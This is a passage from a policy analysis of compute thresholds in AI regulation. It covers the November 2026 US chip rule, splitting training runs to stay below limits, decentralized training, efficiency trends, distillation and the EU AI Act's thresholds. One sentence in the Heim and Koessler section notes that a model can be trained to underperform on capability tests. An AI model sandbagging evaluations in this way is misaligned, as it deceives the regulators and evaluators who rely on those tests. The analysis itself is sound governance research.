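The reply is much weaker when crossing the threshold has serious consequences by itself. Under the November 2026 rule, a data center in Malaysia needs a license to provide a Chinese drug company with 1,000 H100s for chemical simulations, because that number exceeds the cutoff. This is true even if everyone agrees that the company isn't training a language model. The Bureau can consider the purpose when it decides on the license, but the company has to wait for the decision.

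A provider that investigates a customer may be able to tell training from inference, but the rule excludes recommender systems, so the provider would also have to determine what kind of model the customer is training. According to Epoch AI, Meta's recommender systems are large transformers, the same general design as language models, and companies have to train them too. Power and traffic data might show that a customer was training a large model without showing whether it was a recommender system or a language model. The provider would have to rely on the customer's word or ask to see the code.

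## Can a large training run stay below a customer threshold?

A developer that splits a training run among several accounts, providers or periods might keep each purchase below a customer threshold, whether or not it means to avoid the rule. Banks have dealt with a version of this problem for decades.

### The $10,000 rule

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Egan and Heim recount that some customers responded by structuring their deposits, spreading them over several accounts or days so that none reached the limit. Regulators barely enforced the reporting rule from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, banks filed far more reports and customers tried harder to avoid them. Congress later made structuring itself a crime.

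Splitting cash deposits is a crime only if the intent is to avoid a report. A shop that takes in $9,000 a day and deposits it every evening is acting legally, while a shop that takes in $18,000 and deposits half on each of two days to avoid a report is breaking the law. The bank sees the same deposits from both. A similar law for compute would have to distinguish developers who needed three providers from those who used three to stay below a threshold. US export regulations already ban any action intended to evade them, which might cover a deliberate split, but investigators would first have to notice it.

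A large training run is harder to split into parts that stay below a threshold than a large cash deposit is. Ten deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $90,000, and only the depositor links them. The parts of a training run have to produce one model, so either each part continues from the model the previous part produced, or the parts run at the same time and exchange results. A provider may be able to detect the exchanges, and running the parts at the same time in separate places usually takes extra computation.

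### What a rule adds together

The November 2026 rule's limit of 12 million TPP allows 757 H100s, which can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 39 allotments of this size to finish in 100 days, or 15 to finish in nine months.

If a rule with this limit treats every account separately, 39 accounts with 757 chips each are all exempt. If it adds up everything a corporate group rents, those accounts are one customer at 39 times the limit. It makes little sense to argue about whether 12 million is too high or too low until the rule specifies what to add up.

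| What the rule adds up | What the provider or regulator needs | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond each account | Billing records | One company with several accounts |
| A company's accounts at one provider | Identity checks | Affiliates that rent separately |
| A corporate group's accounts at one provider | Ownership records | A group that uses several providers |
| A corporate group's accounts at all providers | Shared or central records | Unrelated companies training one model together |

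Egan and Heim think providers probably already look for single customers posing as several, because they need to enforce their terms of service. Finding affiliates is harder and requires a definition of common ownership. Egan and Heim cite a US Treasury rule under which any individual who owns at least 25 percent of a company or has substantial control over it counts as an owner. Five equal partners would each fall short of 25 percent, so a provider would have to work out who runs the company.

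According to National Law Review, the ownership checks in the November 2026 rule are meant to prevent companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spinoffs. The checks establish whether a customer is covered, but the rule leaves unclear whether two covered customers share one allowance.

The rule's requirement to add up access across linked data centers fits a cloud company with several connected sites. It probably doesn't fit two unrelated operators when a customer connects chips rented from both, since the operators may not know about each other.

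A customer can't get around a limit on the chips it holds at once by splitting a training run into consecutive stages, because every stage faces the same limit. With 757 H100s, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years. If a rule instead limits total FLOP and the count restarts every year, a customer could stay under the limit by spreading the run over several years, so such a rule needs a rolling total.

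A longer rolling period catches slower training runs but also covers more customers who aren't training anything large. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a customer would have to average about 10,700 H100s over nine months, but only 5,300 over 18 months. A busy chatbot company could easily exceed the 18-month average.

### Adding up across providers

A provider can't calculate a customer's total purchases across the industry from its own records. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to find customers who buy from several of them. US antitrust law may restrict this, because the providers are competitors and could use the information to coordinate prices or divide up customers.

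Egan and Heim find some encouragement in a statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed system for sharing information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The comparison is imperfect because a list of the largest buyers of AI chips might help a company set prices, while technical details of a computer virus don't. Egan and Heim recommend that the government publish specific guidance for compute providers and suggest that Congress could protect the sharing by law.

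Providers could also limit what they reveal. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the entries that two lists share. In one version, each provider scrambles its customers' identifiers with a secret key and sends the results to the other provider, which scrambles them again with its own key. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so a customer on both lists ends up with the same code on each. The providers learn only which customers they have in common.

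This method works only if both providers use the same identifier for a customer. Two sister companies with different names would not match unless the providers listed them under their common parent, so the method doesn't replace ownership checks. The providers would need a further step to add up how much compute a shared customer uses.

It would be simpler for every provider to report its large customers to a government agency, which would add up each customer's compute. Competitors would not see each other's business, but the agency would see a lot of it, raising the same privacy objections as the 2024 cloud proposal. An agency could also investigate suspicious customers itself. Egan and Heim think spot checks would be practical because so few companies want very large amounts of compute.

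The November 2026 rule sets up neither arrangement. In its introduction to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says the government will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. The threat of these measures might persuade a government to supervise its data centers more closely, but it would not by itself reveal that the same customer was renting in Malaysia, Norway and Brazil.

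### A method for finding divided runs

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to find divided runs, mostly from information that providers already collect. They assume that:

- fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run
- providers can record the chips, duration, network speed and internet traffic of each job without looking at the customer's code or data
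- providers carry out KYC checks
- providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body, perhaps under customer codes instead of names
- developers want to finish a run within about 18 months.

The method first screens individual jobs. The provider compares each job with limits on total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between servers. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three limits or if the customer declares it to be training. A job that exceeds one or two counts as potentially training, and the provider clears any other job.

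In the second step, the software analyzes all of one customer's flagged jobs together. For every period between the start of the first job and the end of the last, it adds up the compute used by jobs that ran one after another and by jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. The regulator inspects the customer if the total reaches the legal threshold or if the combined speed is high enough for a frontier run.

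Suppose the legal threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and a customer runs five consecutive jobs of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. Each job is well below the threshold, but together they total 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the customer is flagged.

The screening limit has to be well below the legal threshold, or the pieces of a split run would never be added together. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest screening jobs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more. A job at that limit costs about $2.1 million on H100s. All 39 allotments in the earlier example would be large enough to screen. A customer with one such job would have no new duties, but its provider would have to identify the customer and keep a record of the job. Only jobs below the screening limit would therefore be fully exempt.

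The limit on speed addresses developers who might train slowly to avoid attention. Seferis and Fist would set it low enough that a frontier run below it would take at least three or four years, by which time the best models would be far ahead. At 40 percent of peak performance, completing 10²⁶ FLOP in three years takes about 2,700 H100s. Any customer using more than that could be flagged, even if it only runs a chatbot.

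Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they think few companies are involved and an inspection matters little compared with missing a dangerous run. But many companies that never train a frontier model can afford 2,700 H100s, which cost about $70 million a year at late November prices.

They also argue that disguising a job would not defeat the screening, because a customer who adds misleading activity still can't remove the operations, speed and network capacity that training needs.

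### How strong is the argument?

Seferis and Fist argue that detection is feasible, but they did not run the method on any provider's records. They also give no figures for two of the limits, those on the speed of links between servers and on the data exchanged between jobs. They note that public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent frontier training, so nobody yet knows how many divided runs the method would find or how many ordinary customers it would flag.

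The assumption of fewer than ten providers is weak because it counts companies that can host a whole frontier run, while a divided run needs only providers that can host a piece of it. The H100 price listings described earlier came from 34 providers, and a company with a few hundred chips could host a job of 10²⁴ FLOP. Seferis and Fist say the exact number of providers is unimportant. That is true for the calculation, but the number matters for the reporting system, which would have to include many small companies that have never hosted a frontier developer.

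They also describe identity checks as something cloud providers already have to do, but the 2024 US proposal to require them for foreign customers never took effect. The method depends heavily on these checks because it examines one customer's jobs at a time. If a provider doesn't know that two customers belong to the same group, the software won't add their jobs together.

Seferis and Fist consider international reporting mainly a political problem, since the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a common procedure. They suggest that providers might exchange information voluntarily in the meantime. Such an exchange would immediately raise the antitrust question, at least for American companies.

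Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method fails if developers can train parts of a model in separate places with almost no exchange of data. The software would classify the parts as unconnected jobs and would not add up those that ran at the same time. Detection would be even harder if each part could be small. Researchers have trained some parts of models independently and combined them afterward, but Seferis and Fist knew of no one who had done so for a frontier model. If that became possible, they think regulators might need verification built into the chips.

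Short of that, Seferis and Fist expect the exchanges to remain visible. After every step of ordinary training, sites working on one model at the same time exchange roughly as much data as the model itself contains. The experiments they cite reduced this traffic about 500-fold, using models of up to a billion parameters on four servers. Developers have since trained much larger models this way. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold reduction would leave a large, regular flow of data at frontier scale.

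### Models trained across separate sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of training across sites. A large company may divide a run among its own data centers, or many participants may pool their computers over the internet.

A rule that adds up linked data centers can cover a run split across a company's own sites with little difficulty, because one company owns or rents all of them. Companies usually split a run this way to get enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical run that would use 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they try this.

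Training over the internet is a bigger challenge to customer thresholds, since the run may have no single customer. The largest known example as of March 2026 was Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during training. The project expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which together have 288,000 TPP, or 2.4 percent of the limit in the November 2026 rule.

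Each participant kept a full copy of the model and trained it for 30 steps on its own share of the data. It then sent the others a compressed summary of the changes, containing only 64 of every 4,096 values, each rounded to two bits. It added what it had left out to later summaries, so little information was lost. The participants combined the summaries, updated their copies and started the next round. A program scored the contributions and rejected poor ones, since the participants had no reason to trust each other.

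The compression reduced each message more than 146-fold. Because participants also exchanged data only once every 30 steps, total traffic was roughly 4,400 times lower than if they had exchanged uncompressed results after every step. Seferis and Fist considered a much smaller reduction. Each compressed message was still about two gigabytes and went out at regular intervals. But a regulator who assumed a thousandfold reduction could set the limit on data exchange too high.

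*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) went further in opening training to small participants. Its system divides the model itself among machines, so no participant has to store all of it. 330 machines, most with consumer graphics chips on ordinary internet connections, trained a model called Pluralis-8B over 40 days. For each unit of computing power, the system processed 63 percent as much data as a conventional H100 cluster.

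Training a language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in its training data. Covenant-72B therefore took about 6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens, or 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The table compares the two models with INTELLECT-1, an earlier project by the company Prime Intellect.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Grok 4 used |
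|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 8,300 times as much |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1,000 times as much |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 19,000 times as much |

These runs are small by the standards of the rules discussed so far. A covered company with 757 H100s could match the training computation of Covenant-72B in about 18 days, and that of Pluralis-8B in one day, without crossing the November 2026 cutoff. Lidin and colleagues found that Covenant-72B performed about as well on standard tests as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much data.

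### How far can this approach grow?

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the compute used in decentralized training projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years, around mid-2031.

Epoch AI doubts that slow connections will be the main obstacle, because projects have not yet combined all the known ways of reducing traffic. It is less sure that they can gather enough chips. For comparison, it notes that Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, close to the GPT-4 total. The Bitcoin network, whose operators are paid, uses about $30 billion of equipment. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a run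 of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that the largest internet training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times, but it doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

An internet training run could pass a fixed threshold without reaching the frontier. If the compute used in such runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, one would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2027 and 10²⁶ around the start of 2028. The second date seems optimistic for volunteers alone, since a network the size of Folding@home would need well over a year to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. A network that paid its participants, as Bitcoin does, could reach that total much faster.

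Dividing a run among sites also makes it less efficient. Epoch AI cites research in which training at eight sites instead of one had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. By a simple extrapolation, it estimates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one site for the same result. On the same curve, 39 sites would need about twice as much, which would raise the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run on H100s from $207 million to more than $400 million. A well-funded developer might pay that, but for most companies an identity check would be far cheaper than avoiding one. Developers have more reason to divide a run when the alternative is a license that the government may refuse.

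Adding up accounts more thoroughly would not make a customer threshold apply to an open project like Covenant-72B, because its participants are separate people and companies, each with a small amount of hardware. A regulator could easily find such a project, because it has to advertise for participants, but to regulate it would need a rule that applied to the organizers or the finished model.

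## How well does training compute track what a model can do?

Finding large training runs helps a regulator only if those runs produce the models it worries about. If a developer can build an equally capable model with much less compute, the regulator could find every large run and still miss that model.

### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) criticized the two best-known thresholds of the time, 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ FLOP in President Biden's executive order. Hooker was then leading a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* presents the evidence to policymakers.

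Her argument starts from the claim that the relationship between compute and capability is unstable. With cleaner data, better training methods and new model designs, developers can train a more capable model using the same number of operations. On one public leaderboard, the best score by a model with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Developers can also improve a model after the training that a threshold counts, for example by letting it search documents or reason at length before answering.

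Hooker adds that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Regular "scaling laws" describe how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but performance on particular tasks is often erratic. The executive order had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold but did not clearly pose more risk than earlier models.

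She concludes that a fixed number will become outdated because the compute needed for a given ability changes quickly. Fixed cutoffs work for blood pressure or birth weight because those vary in much the same way from year to year. She also points out that neither government explained why it chose its number.

Some of Hooker's examples are weaker than they look because they compare parameter counts rather than training compute. Llama-3 8B beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. But Meta trained the smaller model on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon. At six operations per parameter per token, training Falcon took only about five times as much compute. BLOOM, another large model in her examples that lost to a small one, has 176 billion parameters but used less training compute than Llama-3 8B.

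### Heim and Koessler's defense

Heim and Koessler (2024) accept much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds*. More compute tends to improve a model's predictions, better predictions tend to bring more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to bring more risk. These relationships are all imprecise, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

The case for compute thresholds is mostly practical. A developer can easily estimate a run's compute before starting it, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. The figure is also hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute without improving its methods gets a worse model. Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to its risk, but a developer can run them only once there is a model to test, and can train the model to underperform on them.

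Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute only as a first filter. Crossing the line would lead to a notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer needs. They give three comparisons:

- The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and only then carries out a full ecological risk assessment.
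- The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- EU data protection law requires an impact assessment for some processing of personal data "on a large scale," which most member states define by the number of people affected.

These comparisons support using a rough number to decide whom to examine. They do less to answer Hooker's objection that compute thresholds go out of date, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year, whereas a contaminant's toxicity at a given concentration doesn't change.

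Heim and Koessler also argue that cruder measures should have lighter consequences. A notification requirement fits that principle better than the November 2026 rule's license requirement. They make an exception for rules that affect only a few well-funded companies. For example, they would use compute alone to determine which large compute providers must carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks.

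Both sides reject compute as the sole measure of risk, so they disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Hooker would combine compute with other measures from the start, in an index that picks out the riskiest 5 to 10 percent of models. Heim and Koessler answer that a first filter has to work before the model exists. Compute's usefulness as a filter depends on how many capable models it misses, and there is much more evidence on that now than in 2024.

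### How quickly does a fixed line age?

It is hard to measure how quickly training becomes more efficient, because a test that challenged models in 2022 may be too easy to distinguish those of 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then related each model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

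C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained models of several sizes with the same recipe within each generation. With k fixed, they could calculate how much b had risen among leading models.

The estimated k averaged 0.168, and the estimated b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year. Using ten times as much compute raises C by about 0.39, which is as much as better methods add in about 16 months. A developer could match a rival's model with a tenth of the compute by releasing its own about 16 months later.

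The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. It becomes fourfold if k comes from Llama 2 alone and twentyfold if it comes from Llama 3.1. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has used to reach each capability level, and estimates 60-fold a year using subjective weights for the different levels. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI.)

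Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls only threefold a year, near the low end of these estimates. A regulator sets a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP because models trained with that much compute have just become worrying. After two years, a developer can train an equally capable model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and after four years with 1.2 × 10²⁴, or 1/81 of the threshold. The number of H100s needed for a 100-day run falls from 29,000 to about 3,200 and then 360. At late November 2026 prices, the cost falls from $207 million to $23 million and then $2.6 million.

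| Yearly fall in compute needed | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 7.7 × 10²² |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²² |

After two years at the sixfold rate, about 810 H100s could complete the run in 100 days, only slightly more than the 757 a covered company can use under the November 2026 rule. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that regulators would have to keep lowering a training threshold, and that the approach would probably fail entirely if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

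The four-year figures at the faster rates are probably too pessimistic. Epoch AI notes that if efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, even though their designs are not very different.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, offer a partial explanation. They removed improvements from small models, mostly one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models then needed to perform equally well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, far below the 22,000-fold gain that earlier research had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Most of the difference came from changes that save more compute at larger scales, especially the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which language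 models use today. The transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶.

If this pattern holds, better methods help large developers more than small ones, and the single-chip scenario is further away than a constant yearly rate of improvement implies. But the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 10²³. They also didn't test better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the gains. Their result gives little reassurance about developers who can use 10²⁴ FLOP, a million times the compute of the largest experiment.

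### Capable models trained with less compute

Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index, the ECI, that uses the same method as Ho and colleagues on a different scale. For some models it also estimates training compute:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
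| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly 1/86 of the compute, less than seven months later. That ratio probably exaggerates the general trend. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and Epoch AI suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. The comparison between DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4 is more reliable. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher with a fifth of the compute.

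These results support Hooker. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover GPT-4 but miss three much more capable models. A customer just below the November 2026 cutoff, with 757 H100s running at 40 percent of peak, could do the computation behind DeepSeek-V3.2 in about five and a half months and the computation behind Kimi K2.5 in about seven and a half months. Developing such a model would take longer because experiments also require compute.

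Heim and Koessler's position fares better at the very top. Models that anyone can download, which include Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, or eight points on the index. (GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5 by the same margin.) By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, 18 points above Kimi K2.5. Moonshot itself has moved to larger models. Its Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it by far the largest openly available model, as scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

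It is getting harder to check whether the best models are still the ones with the most training compute. Epoch AI's data has no compute figures for GPT-5.5 or the other leading closed models of 2026.

A high threshold may still let a regulator see new capabilities some months before developers reproduce them in smaller runs, but it can't contain them for long. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that any frontier capability will be widely available within a year in models that run on a personal computer.

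### Training on a larger model's outputs

A developer can save compute by training a small model on answers from a large one, a method usually called distillation. DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1, using versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 as the students. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists the results on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

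| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B model nearly matched R1 on MATH but fell far behind on the other two tests. The smallest model scored only slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing on GPQA. Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill.

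The distillation step itself takes little compute. Epoch AI reports that about four billion tokens of R1's output can be enough. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly 540 H100-hours, which costs about $1,600. The large model and the student's original training are the expensive parts, and other companies may already have paid for both. A $1,600 purchase falls below every customer threshold discussed so far.

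This dependence on a large model partly supports the case for thresholds, because a rule that covers the large model covers the source of the small one's abilities. Developers can also limit access to their best models. But a company can collect a model's outputs even if it can only use the model online. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

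Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the long pass through a large body of text. Later training usually took about 1 percent as much compute, and no more than about 14 percent in any large model they knew of. The EU's AI Act suggests counting fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as well.

Developers have since put far more compute into later training, especially reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI built GPT-5 by scaling up this later training on a smaller model. GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5 but scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5 and 1.60 for GPT-4. An Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

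The first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, came out in September 2024. Since then, the highest score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for models without this ability, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A rule that counted only pre-training would now leave out one of the main sources of progress. A customer threshold avoids this problem, since a provider bills for every stage. But it counts only the later stages if the customer starts from a model that someone else trained.

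Reasoning models also use more computation each time they answer. Hooker cites research in which a group of techniques applied after training, including longer reasoning, had the same effect as multiplying training compute by five to 20. At a factor of 20, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

Heim and Koessler reply that the same techniques also improve larger models, sometimes by more. They doubt that these techniques could let a small model skip several generations. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes inference scaling as a serious challenge to training thresholds but also notes that the gains can level off. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual inference compute might waste most of it.

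Epoch AI's index suggests that today's best models gain little from extra computation per answer. OpenAI's Pro versions, which use more computation on each question, score only one to two points above the ordinary GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The ordinary versions already reason at length in these tests, so the small gap doesn't show that reasoning itself adds little. Broad averages may also hide large gains on the hardest problems.

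Adding inference to a model threshold would be hard because the total would depend on how each user runs the model. A customer threshold already counts inference, so a company that makes up for a small training run with heavy computation afterward could still cross it. But if thousands of users run the same downloaded model, each may stay far below the threshold.

### The opposite error

A fixed compute threshold also covers more ordinary models over time. If the compute used to train leading language models keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run in one year will use 1/25 as much compute as the largest run two years later, and 1/625 as much as the largest four years later. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028.

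Falling hardware costs make it easier for smaller companies to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI now estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, the hardware cost of a fixed amount of computation falls by about four-fifths in four years, although cloud computing prices have risen in 2026. A company might then cross the threshold while training a model that is unremarkable for its time.

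A regulator can't correct both errors by moving a single threshold. It would have to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient to keep covering models of a given capability, but raise it to spare ordinary developers. Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, because society may get better at defending itself and experience may show that models of a certain capability are safer than people feared.

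In the threefold example, a line that followed capability would be at 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP after four years. A run of that size costs $2.6 million at late November 2026 prices, and would cost about $500,000 if rental prices eventually fall in line with Epoch AI's hardware trend. Many small buyers would lose their exemption. Heim and Koessler also mention tying the line to a tenth of the largest run. Based on Grok 4, that would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would spare nearly everyone but also exempt the training runs for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

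## Would a threshold on models or developers work better?

A model threshold avoids several errors of a customer threshold. A chatbot company that rents 10,000 H100s but trains nothing is exempt. Google's training runs count even though Google owns the chips, and the compute for a run split among five cloud companies is added together. But only the developer knows that total for certain, so the regulator has to start with what the developer reports.

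A threshold on company size is easier to check because businesses already keep accounts of their revenue and spending. But those accounts are an even worse guide than cloud bills to what a company is training.

### The EU's threshold for models

The EU's AI Act sorts models partly by the compute used to train them. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The threshold isn't decisive, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

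The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities," meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

Companies that adapt someone else's model are mostly exempt. They take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Kimi K2.5, that third would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $4 million of H100 time at late November prices. The Act also leaves out a model that a company uses only for research and never puts on the EU market, whereas a customer threshold would count the compute used to train it.

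### What counts toward the total

The guidelines let developers estimate compute from their hardware or from the model's design. The hardware formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is their peak speed and U is the share of that speed they achieve. For 3,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40 percent of peak, C is about 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. The other method, for many language models, counts six operations per parameter per token. By that method, a model with 115 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses about the same amount of compute. An 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, unlike in the US measure of total processing performance (TPP).

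As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning and the production of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out:

- failed experiments and exploratory research
- tests of the finished model
- the training of separate models that score its answers
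- the training of a larger model whose outputs it learns from.

Under the last exclusion, a developer can distill a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP into a small one without counting any of that compute, but must count the compute used to generate the larger model's answers if they aren't public. The EU total also leaves out research compute, so it is much smaller than the compute on the developer's cloud bill, which makes the two harder to compare.

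The developer's estimate only has to be accurate to within 30 percent, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 1.17 × 10²⁵. Many models probably lie close to the threshold, and this error could put some of them on the wrong side.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate their total compute before the main training run, because they have to reserve the chips in advance, so the notice may arrive before training starts. A developer that expects to stay below the threshold must keep counting compute, since later fine-tuning could push the model over it.

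When it notifies the Commission, the developer can use actual or forecast test results to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. The developer has the burden of proof, and its extra duties continue while the Commission decides and end if the Commission accepts the argument. Promising good safeguards doesn't help, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent.

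The standard rises as the best models improve, so a developer just above 10²⁵ FLOP should find it easier to win this argument each year. An outdated threshold would then mostly create paperwork, because the developer would still have to prepare a case and the Commission would still have to read it.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It could use this power for models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

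### Where the EU threshold stands in late 2026

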